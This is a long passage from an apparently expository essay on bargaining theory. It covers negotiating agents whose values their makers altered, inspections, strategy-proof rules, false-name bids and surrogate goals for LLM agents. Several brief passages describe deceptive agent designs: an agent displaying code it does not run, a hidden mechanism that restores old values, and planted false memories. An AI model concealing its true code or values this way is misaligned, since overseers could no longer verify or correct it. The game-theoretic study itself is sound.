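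These figures hold only if a caught maker gets nothing. If she can still sell in person for 50, she loses nothing by building an agent when she is caught and earns 30 extra when she isn't, so even a very good inspection won't stop her. If a caught maker gets nothing and also pays a fine of 70, the inspection needs to catch only one altered agent in five to deter her.

An inspection can also wrongly flag a genuine seller's agent, with probability f. To deter builders, the buyer has to refuse altered agents at least 3/8 of the time overall, so if the inspection catches a larger share than that, he can let some flagged agents through. If he refuses only as often as deterrence requires, he loses a share 3/8 × f/d of genuine sales. The table shows these minimum losses.

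| Altered agents flagged (d) | Genuine agents flagged (f) | What the buyer refuses | Genuine sales lost | Suspicion pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no inspection | no inspection | 3/8 of all agents | 37.5% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 5% | all flagged agents and 22% of the rest | 26% | 0.85 |
| 37.5% | 5% | all flagged agents | 5% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 10% | half of the flagged agents | 5% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 75% | half of the flagged agents | 37.5% | 0.80 |

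The inspection in the last row catches three quarters of altered agents, but it also flags three quarters of genuine ones, so it is no better than refusing at random. Once an inspection catches more than 3/8 of altered agents, only the ratio of false alarms to true alarms matters.

A buyer should also expect many of his alarms to be false. Suppose 95 of every 100 agents he meets are genuine and five come from makers who ignore his policy. If his inspection flags 75% of altered agents and 10% of genuine ones, it will flag about 13 agents, and fewer than four of those will have been altered. He still has to refuse some of the flagged agents, or the inspection won't deter anyone.

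Without an inspection, a genuine seller loses 7.5 on average because the buyer suspects her values were altered, so she would pay up to 7.5 to prove her history. If proof costs less, genuine sellers will supply it, and the buyer can treat a seller without proof as altered.

In all these cases the buyer must make himself refuse deals that would benefit him. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* analyses a model in which refusing takes no such discipline. A claimant demands part of a pie, and the responder sees only a noisy signal of how much she demanded. If he always accepted, she would demand more than the deal is worth to him. In every equilibrium in which they sometimes agree, she demands the whole pie and he sometimes refuses. In the best of these equilibria, he accepts whenever the signal falls below a cutoff. He loses nothing by refusing, because she would get the whole pie if he accepted.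 The buyer in the sale loses 20 each time he refuses, so he can't rely on the same mechanism, but unlike the responder, he keeps some of the gain from trade.

### Evidence of an agent's past

The buyer needs evidence that appears more often with altered agents than with genuine ones. An agent's source code is poor evidence because a genuine seller's agent and an altered one can have identical code. Any inspection of the code will then flag both or neither, so f equals d and the buyer learns nothing about which owner he is dealing with.

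Asking the agent doesn't help either. It may not know how it was made, or its maker may have given it false memories of a long attachment to the item. Even its present values may be uncertain, because the code it displays may not be the code it runs, or may contain a hidden mechanism that later restores its old values. The two sides could avoid the problem of forged code by building a new negotiating agent together, with each side watching what goes in. But they would still have to agree on the valuation to give it, which is what the buyer and seller originally disagreed about.

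Training records are more useful, because they can show what the developer rewarded. If the developer raised the agent's valuation after practice rounds against simulated buyers, the purpose is fairly clear. But the developer usually keeps these records, so she can edit them or leave some out.

A seller can mislead a buyer with entirely accurate training records. Suppose random variation in training spreads agents' valuations of an item evenly between 0 and 66. If the seller trains ten agents and sends the one that values the item most, that agent will value it at 60 on average, while the average agent from the same process values it at 33. The chosen agent's log contains no sign of manipulation, because the seller never interfered with its training. The buyer can't detect the selection without knowing about the other nine agents.

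Earlier versions of the agent can show when its values changed. A jump from 0 to 60 in the week before the talks looks more suspicious than a valuation that has stayed the same for three years. If an independent party kept dated copies, the seller can't rewrite them. But a dated copy proves only that this version existed, and she may have stored several with different valuations so she could produce whichever suits her. A seller who plans far enough ahead can also set the valuation at 60 in the first version, so that there is no change to find.

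The buyer can also check whether the agent's maker had a motive to raise its valuation. He learns little from finding one, since nearly every seller would like a higher price, but he learns more from finding none. If a developer on a flat fee trained the agent for some other job before anyone thought of selling the item, the valuation of 60 probably wasn't aimed at buyers. The buyer would still need to check that the seller had no choice of agents.

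The maker's past choices with her own money are better evidence, because they are expensive to fake. Suppose she was selling in person last year and turned down an offer of 30. Anyone who valued the item at 60 would have done the same. If she valued it at 0, refusing lost her 30. A valuation of 60 would now add the same amount to her price, so she gains nothing by pretending. But if she has ten such items to sell, one refusal might earn her an extra 30 on each of the others.

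One of Armstrong's suggestions for dealing with liars was to do this sort of checking, working out what the other side really values from its code, history and reactions. A bargainer could also refuse to trade with anyone who makes their values hard to discover, or make only trades that such a partner can't exploit. This puts the burden of keeping good records on the partner, who can do it with less effort than the bargainer would need to reconstruct them. But it is harsh on genuine partners who never expected to need records.

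### Hiding one's own values

Armstrong also suggested two defences that require no knowledge of the other side's past. A bargainer can hide its own utility function, or make the other side deal with many different partners. Both make it harder for the other side to choose a false utility function that gets it a better deal. They also help against agents whose values were set by someone else, because whoever sets those values faces the same difficulty.

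Suppose the seller has to use one agent for many buyers, whose valuations of the item are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The agent sells to every buyer who values the item more than it does, at a price halfway between the two valuations. Giving the agent a higher valuation raises the price of each sale but reduces the number of sales. The seller earns the most on average when the agent values the item at about 33. A buyer who values the item at 100 then pays about 67. If the seller had known his valuation and built an agent just for him, she would have set the agent's valuation at something like 99, and he would have paid about 99.5. A lone buyer gets the same protection if he can hide his valuation until the seller has finished building the agent.

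The seller still profits from altering her agent's values, though much less than before. She earns 33 per buyer on average, compared with 25 if she bargained in person. Buyers who value the item below 33 now go without it, which wastes about 11% of the total gains from trade. The protection disappears if the seller learns each buyer's valuation first and can afford a separate agent for each one, which may cost her very little with software.

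Armstrong was unsure how exploitable bargaining would be if both sides hid their values. He hoped that mutual ignorance might point to one best bargaining solution, which would reward lying as little as possible while keeping as much of the gain from trade as possible. He also noted that people who bargain repeatedly can punish an exploitative partner by trusting them less or damaging their reputation. An agent's maker can evade this punishment by sending her next agent under another name, unless the buyers know who built it.

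### Makers who profit from doubt itself

A maker can gain by making her agent unpredictable, even if she doesn't make it tougher than she is. In *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, Konrad and Thum (2020) studied a buyer and a seller who know each other's valuations but can each send a delegate whose valuation nobody knows exactly. Each delegate's valuation is equally likely to be above or below its sender's by the same amount, so on average the two are equal.

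To see why this helps, suppose the seller can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer comes in person, she asks for just under 100 and gets nearly the whole gain. Suppose instead that he sends a delegate that is equally likely to value the item at 67 or 133. She can ask for 67 and be sure of a sale, or ask for 133 and sell half the time. Both give her about 67 on average, and if the buyer makes the spread slightly narrower, she prefers the sure sale. He then pays about 67 and gains about 33, even though his delegate values the item, on average, as much as he does. If the spread were much wider, she would ask for the higher price and risk losing the sale.

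The seller can respond with an unpredictable delegate of her own. If her delegate is equally likely to value the item at 20 or to be willing to pay 20 to get rid of it, the buyer can use a spread of only about 27 before one of her two possible delegates starts gambling. He then gains 27 instead of 33. Konrad and Thum found many equilibria in which both sides use somewhat unpredictable delegates. In a large set of them, the sale is as likely to go through as it would be without delegates, and the buyer gains.

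Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, extended the idea to countries negotiating over something that benefits both, such as cutting emissions. A delegate may have private political reasons not to sign, or may privately welcome the deal. Negotiators with a long public record are predictable, so a country can benefit from sending a newcomer whose preferences the other side doesn't know. In their model, the country that receives the offer always gains from some opacity, provided it can produce the public good more cheaply than the other country. The countries always reach agreement, but they provide too little of the public good because the terms have to suit a delegate who is reluctant to sign.

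Evidence of an agent's present values is more useful than evidence of their history when the present values are hidden, and less useful when they are easy to read. In the sale with one offer, knowing how the buyer chose his delegate doesn't help the seller, because he doesn't know its exact valuation himself. She needs to know the delegate's present valuation. If she did, she would ask one kind of delegate for 67 and the other for 133, and the buyer would gain nothing on average. The buyer who faces an agent that values the item at 60 can easily read its present values, but he needs to know their history.

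Under the original-values rule, the seller would ignore the delegate's valuation and ask for just under 100 every time. She would sell half the time and earn about 50 instead of 67. But this would remove the buyer's reason for sending an unpredictable delegate, because he gains almost nothing at that price. As with the made agent, the policy benefits her only if enough buyers learn about it and respond.

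### Values shaped by selection

Bargaining can influence an agent's values without anyone choosing them. When people with certain values do better in negotiations, those values will spread if these people have more children or others imitate them. Economists model this with a population whose preferences may differ from their material interests. People act on their preferences, and those who gain the most materially become more numerous. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, applied this method to randomly paired bargainers who can see how tough their opponents are. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

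*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004), a companion paper, works through an example. The seller's and buyer's true valuations are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Each submits a sealed price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Both shade their prices to get a better deal, so they trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 points more than the seller does. While they bargain, a tough seller sincerely feels that the item is worth more to her than it is, and a tough buyer that it is worth less to him. Selection converges on a bias of 10 points on each side.

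With those biases, the pair trade only when their true valuations are at least 40 apart. The chance of a sale falls from 28% to 18%, and the average gain per meeting falls by 23%, from about 14.1 to 10.8. Each bias helps the person who has it, given the other's bias, but both would be better off if neither had one.

The biases also grow when a planner tries to fix the problem. If nobody were biased, the planner could maximise the gains from trade by paying each side 16.7 for completing a sale, funded by a tax on everyone. But the subsidy gives the two sides more to bargain over, so selection makes them tougher. The planner then has to pay each side 33.3 to achieve the same result, and at that subsidy each bias has grown from 10 to 16.7.

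Heifetz and colleagues also ask which values the planner should try to satisfy. The subsidy of 33.3 is best if the planner counts the valuations people hold when they aren't bargaining. If the planner counts their valuations during the negotiation, the best subsidy is only 5.6, because a biased seller minds less about failing to sell. This resembles the buyer's choice between original and present values, although a planner who chooses wrongly wastes public money, whereas the buyer might overpay or lose a purchase.

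These results depend on bargainers being able to see each other's toughness. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) found that in a game with one take-it-or-leave-it offer, selection eliminates responders committed to rejecting low offers, unless the proposer can directly observe the commitment. A hidden commitment loses its owner some deals without improving the offers, much as a hidden contract does in Katz's argument. However, in a two-stage version where both sides make demands, tough behaviour survives and can waste almost the whole surplus.

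Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's 2007 model covers cases between these extremes, in which people see an opponent's preferences only some of the time. They found that selection can destabilise even strict equilibria, in which anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse, if people occasionally see an opponent's preferences perfectly, no matter how rarely. This can change which values survive. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that every strict equilibrium remains stable if each observation reveals almost nothing, however frequent the observations are. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the 2007 approach to cases in which the two sides come from separate populations, as buyers and sellers might.

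The evolved toughness in these models has a drawback that also appeared with agents that someone had made. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) models how selection acts on how much people like or dislike conflict. Being "irrationally" tough wins them better bargains but also leads to more wasteful conflict.

A single buyer has almost no influence on which human temperaments spread, but may have more on which software spreads. Suppose a firm runs thousands of selling agents, copies those that earn the most and deletes the rest, without looking at their values. If buyers always pay 80, agents that value the item at 60 will earn 80 and replace agents that value it at 0, which earn 50. If buyers accept 80 just under 5/8 of the time, the agents that value the item at 60 earn slightly less than 50 on average and don't spread.

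The condition is again that 80a is less than 50, but the buyers' policy can work without anyone foreseeing it. The policy has to be common among the buyers those agents meet, and the firm has to keep copying agents long enough for the difference in earnings to matter. A single large buyer that accounts for most of a firm's sales could have this effect. The problem would never show up in the training records, because nobody at the firm intended to make its agents tougher.

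### Agents that differ from their makers by mistake

An agent can also have the wrong values because its maker failed to give it the right ones. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) studied people who each leave their decisions to a machine. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. A car may act against its passenger's wishes by taking the motorway when the passenger would prefer the view. Even if each car wants what its passenger wants, the two may fail to work together and cause congestion by choosing the same road.

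They propose a score for how closely an agent's values match those of the person it represents. Each utility function is first rescaled so that its zero point and unit no longer matter. If û and u are the rescaled utility functions of the person and the agent, the score is

1 − ½ × (distance between û and u).

It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.

The table applies the score to three agents that might represent a seller who values the item at 0, using the rescaling from the experiments. The possible outcomes are no sale and a sale at 20, 50 or 80. One agent would pay 60 to get rid of the item.

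| Agent's valuation of the item | Match with the seller's values | Price under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 80 |
| −60 | 0.82 | 20 |

The eager agent costs the seller 30, but its values are much closer to hers than those of the tough agent, which earns her an extra 30. Both she and the eager agent dislike failing to sell, while the tough agent prefers no sale to a sale at 50. So the score measures how far an agent's values have moved but not whether the move helps its owner in a negotiation.

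Sourbut and colleagues use the score to put an upper bound on the people's total loss, compared with the best outcome they could have reached together. The bound rises with the mismatch between people and agents, the agents' individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate. Another term accounts for agents weighing one person's interests against another's differently from how the people's own utilities would. Sourbut and colleagues also show that even perfectly rational agents that share their owners' values can end up with almost the worst result for the owners in a game's only equilibrium.

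In computer tests on small random games, people did better as each of these qualities improved, and how well values matched mattered more than how capable the agents were. But the tests concern total welfare, which the sale price doesn't change because it only moves money from one side to the other. Sourbut and colleagues also say they don't focus on how people respond to each other's choice of agents. Their results therefore help explain what a maker risks by being careless, but don't show the buyer how to recognise a calculating maker.

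Their work on measurement is more relevant to the buyer. They estimated their scores from samples of outcomes, each listed with its value to the agents and to the people they represented. They found it far easier to estimate how well values match than how capable agents are. With such data from past deals, the buyer could discover that the seller and her agent want different things. But he would need to know what those deals were really worth to the seller, and a seller who altered her agent on purpose will try to hide that.

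A buyer who finds a mismatch would still need to know whether it was an accident. How the maker treats her other mistakes can help him decide. Accidents should produce some agents that sell for too little and some that hold out for too much. If she quickly retrains any agent that sells for 20 but leaves alone the ones that get 80, she is choosing which accidents to keep, and the buyer has the same reason to resist those agents as if she had set the valuation of 60 herself.

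## Bargaining rules that leave nothing to gain from altered values

The buyer could stop worrying about the selling agent's history if the two bargained under a rule that never rewards a maker for changing her agent's values. Strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their values, have this property. But traders who use them usually miss some of the gains from trade.

### Why the same rules stop liars and makers

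Let u be the seller's utility function and v whatever the other side reports. Write f(u, v) for the outcome the rule picks from those two reports. If the rule is strategy-proof, then for any other report r that the seller could make,

u(f(u, v)) ≥ u(f(r, v)).

If she sends an agent with different values and it reports r, the outcome f(r, v) is worth u(f(r, v)) to her. By the inequality, she would have done at least as well with an agent that shared her values and reported them. This is true for every v, so it holds whether the other side is honest, lies or has built its own agent.

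The proof supports Shlomi's comparison between altered values and lies, because a rule that removes the motive for one also removes the motive for the other. Making lies impossible doesn't remove the motive to alter values. Suppose an inspector reads every bargainer's current values and passes them to the Nash solution. The seller can no longer falsely claim to value the item at 60, but if she builds an agent that really values it at 60, the inspector will confirm the figure and she will still get 80.

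Even with a perfect inspector, a rule has to be strategy-proof to remove every gain from altering values. If a maker would gain by lying about an agent's values, it can get the same outcome by building an agent that really has the values it would have claimed. Armstrong proved that every symmetric, Pareto optimal rule rewards some lies, so every such rule also rewards some alterations.

### Agents that can walk out

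The proof assumes that an agent's values affect the outcome only through what it reports. Random dictatorship, a rule that picks one side at random and lets it choose the outcome, shows why this assumption matters. In the sale, the seller would choose a price of 100 and the buyer a price of 0, so the average price is 50. If the losing side has to accept the result, neither side can gain by sending an altered agent.

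Suppose instead that the loser can walk out. When the buyer wins the toss against an agent that values the item at 60, he chooses a price of 60 rather than 0, because the agent would leave if he went lower. When the agent wins, it still chooses 100. The average price is now 80, the same as under the Nash solution. The agent didn't need to misreport anything, because its willingness to leave limited what the buyer could choose.

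An agent's values can also affect the outcome through threats or the disagreement point. Under strong delegation, Segendorff's agents decide what their nations will do if the talks fail. A rule that gives each nation at least what it would get without a deal must depend on those decisions, even if it doesn't depend on the tastes the agents report. A strategy-proof rule therefore protects the buyer only if it binds both sides to the result, or if neither side can get better terms by refusing it.

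### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out how restrictive strategy-proofness is when a group chooses from a finite list of options. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn everyone's ranking of the options into a lottery over them. He gave three examples of strategy-proof rules:

- Draw one ballot at random and choose its top option. This is random dictatorship.
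- Draw two options at random and let the voters choose between them by majority.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

He then proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral, meaning that only one person can affect the outcome, or duple, meaning that only two fixed options can ever win.

Bargaining solutions depend on how strongly each side prefers one option to another, as well as on how each side ranks the options. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the theorem to cover such rules. In this version, the players can choose from any finite set of strategies, which could include detailed reports of their utilities. If every player has a dominant strategy whatever their utility function, the rule is again a lottery over unilateral and duple rules, at least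 when the players use dominant strategies.

The five-option example from Armstrong's proof shows how much the players can lose this way. In the first situation, both players value option Q at 0.95, but X slightly prefers R, which is worth nothing to Y, and Y slightly prefers P, which is worth nothing to X. Random dictatorship always picks R or P, so each player expects only 0.5. Drawing two options and voting between them, with a coin toss to break ties, gives each player 0.66 on average. This does better because Q is sometimes one of the two options, but it can also select an option that both players like less than Q.

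The pair-drawing rule shows that random dictatorship isn't the only strategy-proof rule. Gibbard used it as a counterexample to a claim by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, at least on one reading of that claim. But when there are three or more options, random dictatorship, meaning a lottery over dictators, is the only kind of strategy-proof rule that never selects an option when everyone prefers another. If the lottery itself must also be Pareto optimal, so that no other lottery would suit everyone better, the same person has to be dictator every time.

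Ties in the players' preferences complicate the theorem, because a dictator who likes several options equally could let another player choose among them. This rule is strategy-proof, but it isn't a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when players can be indifferent between options, no extension of random dictatorship is both strategy-proof and efficient, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

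### Random dictatorship in the division example

When A and B divide one unit of a good, the winner of the coin toss takes all of it. They end up with the same coin toss when both exaggerate their appetite for risk. A therefore again expects a utility of 0.5, instead of the 0.71 she would get from an equal split, and B is no better off.

But always splitting the unit equally is also strategy-proof, because the rule ignores what the players report. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, since a rule that nobody can influence counts as unilateral. The equal split is also Pareto optimal here, because A and B both want more of the good. Everyone knows this, so the rule doesn't have to be efficient for people who would rather have less. Gibbard's result about dictators therefore doesn't apply, since it requires a rule to be efficient for every possible set of preferences.

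The equal split works less well when the players want different things. Ann, who prefers bread, and Ben, who prefers wine, would each get a utility of 0.50 from half the loaf and half the bottle. If Ann had two thirds of the loaf and Ben two thirds of the bottle, each would get 0.53. A rule that ignores their tastes can't produce this division. Armstrong's example doesn't even have an obvious equal split.

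### Fixed prices

In the sale, a strategy-proof rule can let either side refuse, as long as refusing doesn't change the price. Suppose an outsider sets a price of 50 before anyone builds an agent. The item is sold if both sides accept, and otherwise there is no sale and no further bargaining. A seller who values the item at 0 earns 50 by sending an agent that shares her values. If she sends an agent that values the item at 60, the agent refuses and she earns nothing.

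A genuine seller who values the item at 60 also refuses. The buyer values it at 100, so they miss out on a gain of 40 that they could have shared. Both do worse than under the buyer's policy of random refusals, which still let them trade about five times in eight.

Both kinds of seller would accept a price of 61, which would leave the buyer with 39. If the outsider knows that no seller genuinely values the item at more than 60, she can set this price without losing any sales, and altering an agent still won't raise it. But this requires her to know the range of genuine valuations. If she estimates it from the agents that turn up, makers can raise the price by sending tougher ones, although any one maker among many will have little effect.

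As with random refusals, a failed sale must also be final, or sellers will build agents that wait for a better offer.

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that when one buyer and one seller have private valuations, posted prices are essentially the only rules that give both a dominant strategy. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, state the conditions for this result, which are that neither side ends up worse off than without a trade and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The price can be random, as long as the valuations the two sides report don't affect it. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result to several goods for rules that don't involve chance.

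Relaxing one of these conditions can increase the gains from trade. Schwartz and Wen found a rule that lets the buyer pay more than the seller receives, with the difference going to neither. On average, this rule produces larger gains than any posted price.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A fixed price makes honesty the best policy whatever the other side does. Perhaps fewer sales would fail under a rule that asked for less. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, required only that honesty be best on average for someone who expects the other side to be honest too. They proved that even then no rule can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if the following conditions hold:

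- Each side knows its own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are indifferent to risk and value money linearly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

The second condition rules out cases in which only a few valuations are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller values the item at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Likewise, the price of 61 works because the sellers in that case value the item at either 0 or 60.

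The theorem applies if each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The table compares the average gain from trade per meeting under different arrangements. The last row comes from Heifetz, Segev and Talley's work on bargainers whose toughness evolved.

| Arrangement | When the two sides trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale happens | the buyer values the item more | 16.7 |
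| The best rule without a subsidy | the buyer values it at least 25 more | 14.1 |
| A fixed price of 50 | the seller's valuation is below 50 and the buyer's above | 12.5 |
| Sealed prices between bargainers with evolved toughness | the buyer values it at least 40 more | 10.8 |

The best rule gives the same result as that sealed-price game between unbiased bargainers, where each sale is made at the average of the two prices. It does better than the fixed price but protects less well against altered values. Suppose a seller who values the item at 0 secretly sends an agent that values it at 60. The agent submits a price of 65 and sells only to buyers who value the item at 85 or more. The seller earns about 10 on average, compared with 28 if the agent had shared her values. This calculation assumes buyers bargain as they would with anyone else. If they can see that an agent is tough, they adjust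 their own prices, and moderate toughness can be profitable, as it was for Heifetz, Segev and Talley's bargainers.

Fixed prices can do worse in other settings. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the median seller values the item less than the median buyer does. When valuations are spread evenly, the loss is a quarter of the possible gains.

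An outsider could save every sale by subsidizing honest reports. The buyer would pay the seller's reported valuation, the seller would receive the buyer's reported valuation, and the outsider would cover the difference. Each side's report would affect whether they trade but not its own price, so honesty would be a dominant strategy. A seller facing the buyer who values the item at 100 would receive 100 whether her agent values it at 0 or 60, and a genuine seller could also trade.

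The subsidy is expensive, averaging 16.7 per meeting when valuations are spread evenly, which is as much as the trades are worth in total. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The buyer and seller could also collude to cheat the outsider. If the buyer claims to value the item at 1,000, the seller receives 1,000 and can share it with him.

The theorem also depends on how people value money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if changes in their wealth affect their preferences strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. Their result weakens the case that private information must prevent some worthwhile trades, but it doesn't apply to the sale, because both sides there value money linearly.

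### Terms that nobody would choose afterwards

Bargains over several goods have a similar drawback, even if the two sides settle how to share the gains before they learn what they want. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives the example of two people dividing food and sports equipment. One will turn out either to want both strongly, especially the equipment, or to want both only mildly and prefer the food. The other likes a balanced mix.

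If they could verify his tastes, the best plan would give him nearly everything when he was passionate and very little when he wasn't. But they can't, so under that plan he would always claim to be passionate. To discourage false claims, the plan has to give him less when he claims to be passionate and more when he doesn't. It also has to give anyone who claims to be passionate less food and more equipment than would otherwise make sense, because a mildly interested person prefers food and so gains less by lying.

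If he really is passionate, both people would then like to swap some of the equipment for food. But he would lie if he expected a swap later, so Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the two sides need a binding commitment not to renegotiate. Only one person reports his tastes here, so the proof about made agents applies directly. Under such a plan, he also has no reason to send a representative more passionate than he is. If the two sides can renegotiate, lying and altering values both become worthwhile again.

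### Building the alterations into the rule

A commenter on LessWrong, in a discussion of fair bargaining, suggested another way to stop AI systems from gaining by altering themselves. A designer would take any bargaining rule and work out how each player would want to change its utility function under it. The outcome under a new rule would then be whatever the old rule gives for the changed functions. Players would have no reason to alter themselves, because the new rule would already apply the best alteration for each of them. The commenter accepted that the new rule might lose some of the old one's attractive properties, but argued that the old rule never really had them if its users were going to alter themselves.

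Economists call the same idea the revelation principle. As Myerson and Satterthwaite explain, a coordinator privately asks each side for its valuation, works out what that side would have done in an equilibrium of the original game, and does that on its behalf. In the sealed-price game, if a seller tells the coordinator that she values the item at 60, the coordinator submits a price of 65 for her. If she could gain by lying to the coordinator, she could also have gained by submitting a different price herself, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium.

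The proposal works well in the division example. In Crawford and Varian's analysis, each player's dominant strategy is to report a linear utility function, so the new rule would treat both players' utility as linear and always split the unit equally. No change to A's attitude to risk could get her more. This result depends on Crawford and Varian's assumption that nobody can claim to enjoy risk, because without that assumption the players have no dominant strategies.

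An objection raised in the same discussion applies to the proposal in the sale. The best way for one player to alter itself depends on how the others alter themselves. Every pair of matching agents is an equilibrium, so any price from 0 to 100 could be the outcome, and the new rule needs some way to choose one.

Suppose the new rule chooses the middle of the range of possible prices. When the seller values the item at 0, the range is 0 to 100 and the price is 50. If she first changes her valuation to 60, the range is 60 to 100 and the price is 80. This rule is the Nash solution again, so she gains as much from altering her values as before. If the rule instead chooses the possible price closest to 50, she can still raise the price to 60 by changing her valuation to 60.

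To remove her gain completely, the rule must prevent a sale whenever 50 is outside the range. The proposal allows this, because the game between makers also has an equilibrium in which they don't trade. But the new rule is then equivalent to a fixed price of 50, and it prevents the same sale with the genuine seller.

The two examples differ because A's best alteration doesn't depend on B. If she changes her utility function, the rule changes only what it does on her behalf. If the seller in the sale example changes hers, the rule also changes what it does for the buyer and makes him concede more. The proposal is therefore reliable when each player has a dominant strategy, but otherwise it can bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

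Another reply in the discussion suggested looking at the values that led a player to choose its present utility function. This is close to the original-values rule, and it too would require the buyer to investigate the agent's history.

### Sending more agents instead of different ones

A strategy-proof rule stops a maker from gaining by sending an agent with different values, but she may still gain by sending a second agent. Suppose A and B divide one unit, both have linear utilities, and the Nash solution gives each half. If A sends two agents and the rule counts them as separate parties, each of the three parties gets a third. A then collects two thirds without altering anyone's values. Random dictatorship has the same weakness, because A would hold two of the three ballots.

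If A sends k agents against B's one, her side gets k/(k + 1) of the unit, so nine agents would win her 90%. B can respond by sending more agents too. Suppose each agent costs a hundredth of the unit. If one side sends 25 agents, the other does best by sending 25 as well. Each side then gets half, as it would have if both had sent one agent, but together they have spent half the unit on agents.

The same arithmetic produces the joint-bargaining paradox, which John Harsanyi observed. If three people divide a dollar equally and two of them merge into a single party, the merged party gets half, so its members get a quarter each instead of a third. This is a paradox because people often join forces to bargain more effectively. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extended the Nash solution to groups whose preferences combine those of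 their members. They found that forming a group doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, though it can in other situations.

One such situation is bargaining over separate deals. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider two cable operators, each negotiating with a different broadcaster. If the operators merge, they can count on the income from one deal while they negotiate the other, which can make them bolder. They also share the risk of a breakdown. Suppose each operator has a square-root utility like A's and each broadcaster has a linear one. An operator on its own gets a third of the gains from its deal. If the operators merge and split their income equally, they get about 46% of the gains from each deal. A maker would therefore want to send several agents to a negotiation that needs everyone's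 consent, but might prefer a single agent for several separate negotiations.

Auction designers face a similar problem when one bidder can use several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name, however many names they have. This is a stronger requirement than strategy-proofness. They show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which is strategy-proof when everyone uses one name, is not false-name-proof. This auction gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner the loss their presence causes the other bidders.

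In their example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. If the first bidder uses one name, he wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If he uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, both names win. Without the first name's bid, the rival would have won and the other bidders would have received 12 in value instead of 7, so the first name pays the difference of 5. The second name also pays 5, so the bidder gets both goods for 10 instead of 12.

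Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can be both false-name-proof and always Pareto efficient. The following figures illustrate their proof:

1. Suppose two people each want a different good and value it at 10, while a rival values the pair at 12. An efficient auction gives the two people their goods. Either could have won with a bid just above 2, so neither can be charged much more than 2, or it would pay to bid less.
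2. One person who values each good at 10 could pose as both of them and get the pair for about 4. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge such a person no more than about 4 when he uses a single name.
3. Someone who values each good at only 5 should lose to the rival, who values the pair at 12. But if he claims to value each at 10, he wins the pair for about 4. The pair is worth 10 to him, so lying pays.

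Yokoo and colleagues show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is false-name-proof, meaning that no bidder gains by using false names, if an extra bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds, for instance, when the auction sells identical goods and nobody values an additional one more than the one before. False names help in their example because the rival wants both goods or nothing.

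The sale at a fixed price doesn't have this weakness, because the seller has only one item and sending ten agents won't change the price of 50. In the division example, a rule that gives half to each side is equally safe, but only if whoever applies it can tell which agents belong to the same side. For a rule that gives equal shares to everyone who turns up, they need to know who made each agent. A maker with several anonymous agents has good reason to hide that she made them, even if their values are identical to her own.

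## Adding goals that redirect threats without changing the deal

When a seller builds an agent that values her item at 60, she gains 30 and the buyer loses 30, so he has good reason to resist the change. Other changes help the maker without hurting anyone else. The best-studied ones deal with threats, which can hurt both sides when the victim refuses to give in and the threatener carries them out.

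*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Bob leaves some of his business decisions to an AI agent. His rival Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

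Bob can prepare for this by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that threats can target instead of anything he cares about. He makes the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending $100 on the ads. Bob himself doesn't mind if she burns her money. The threat then goes as follows:

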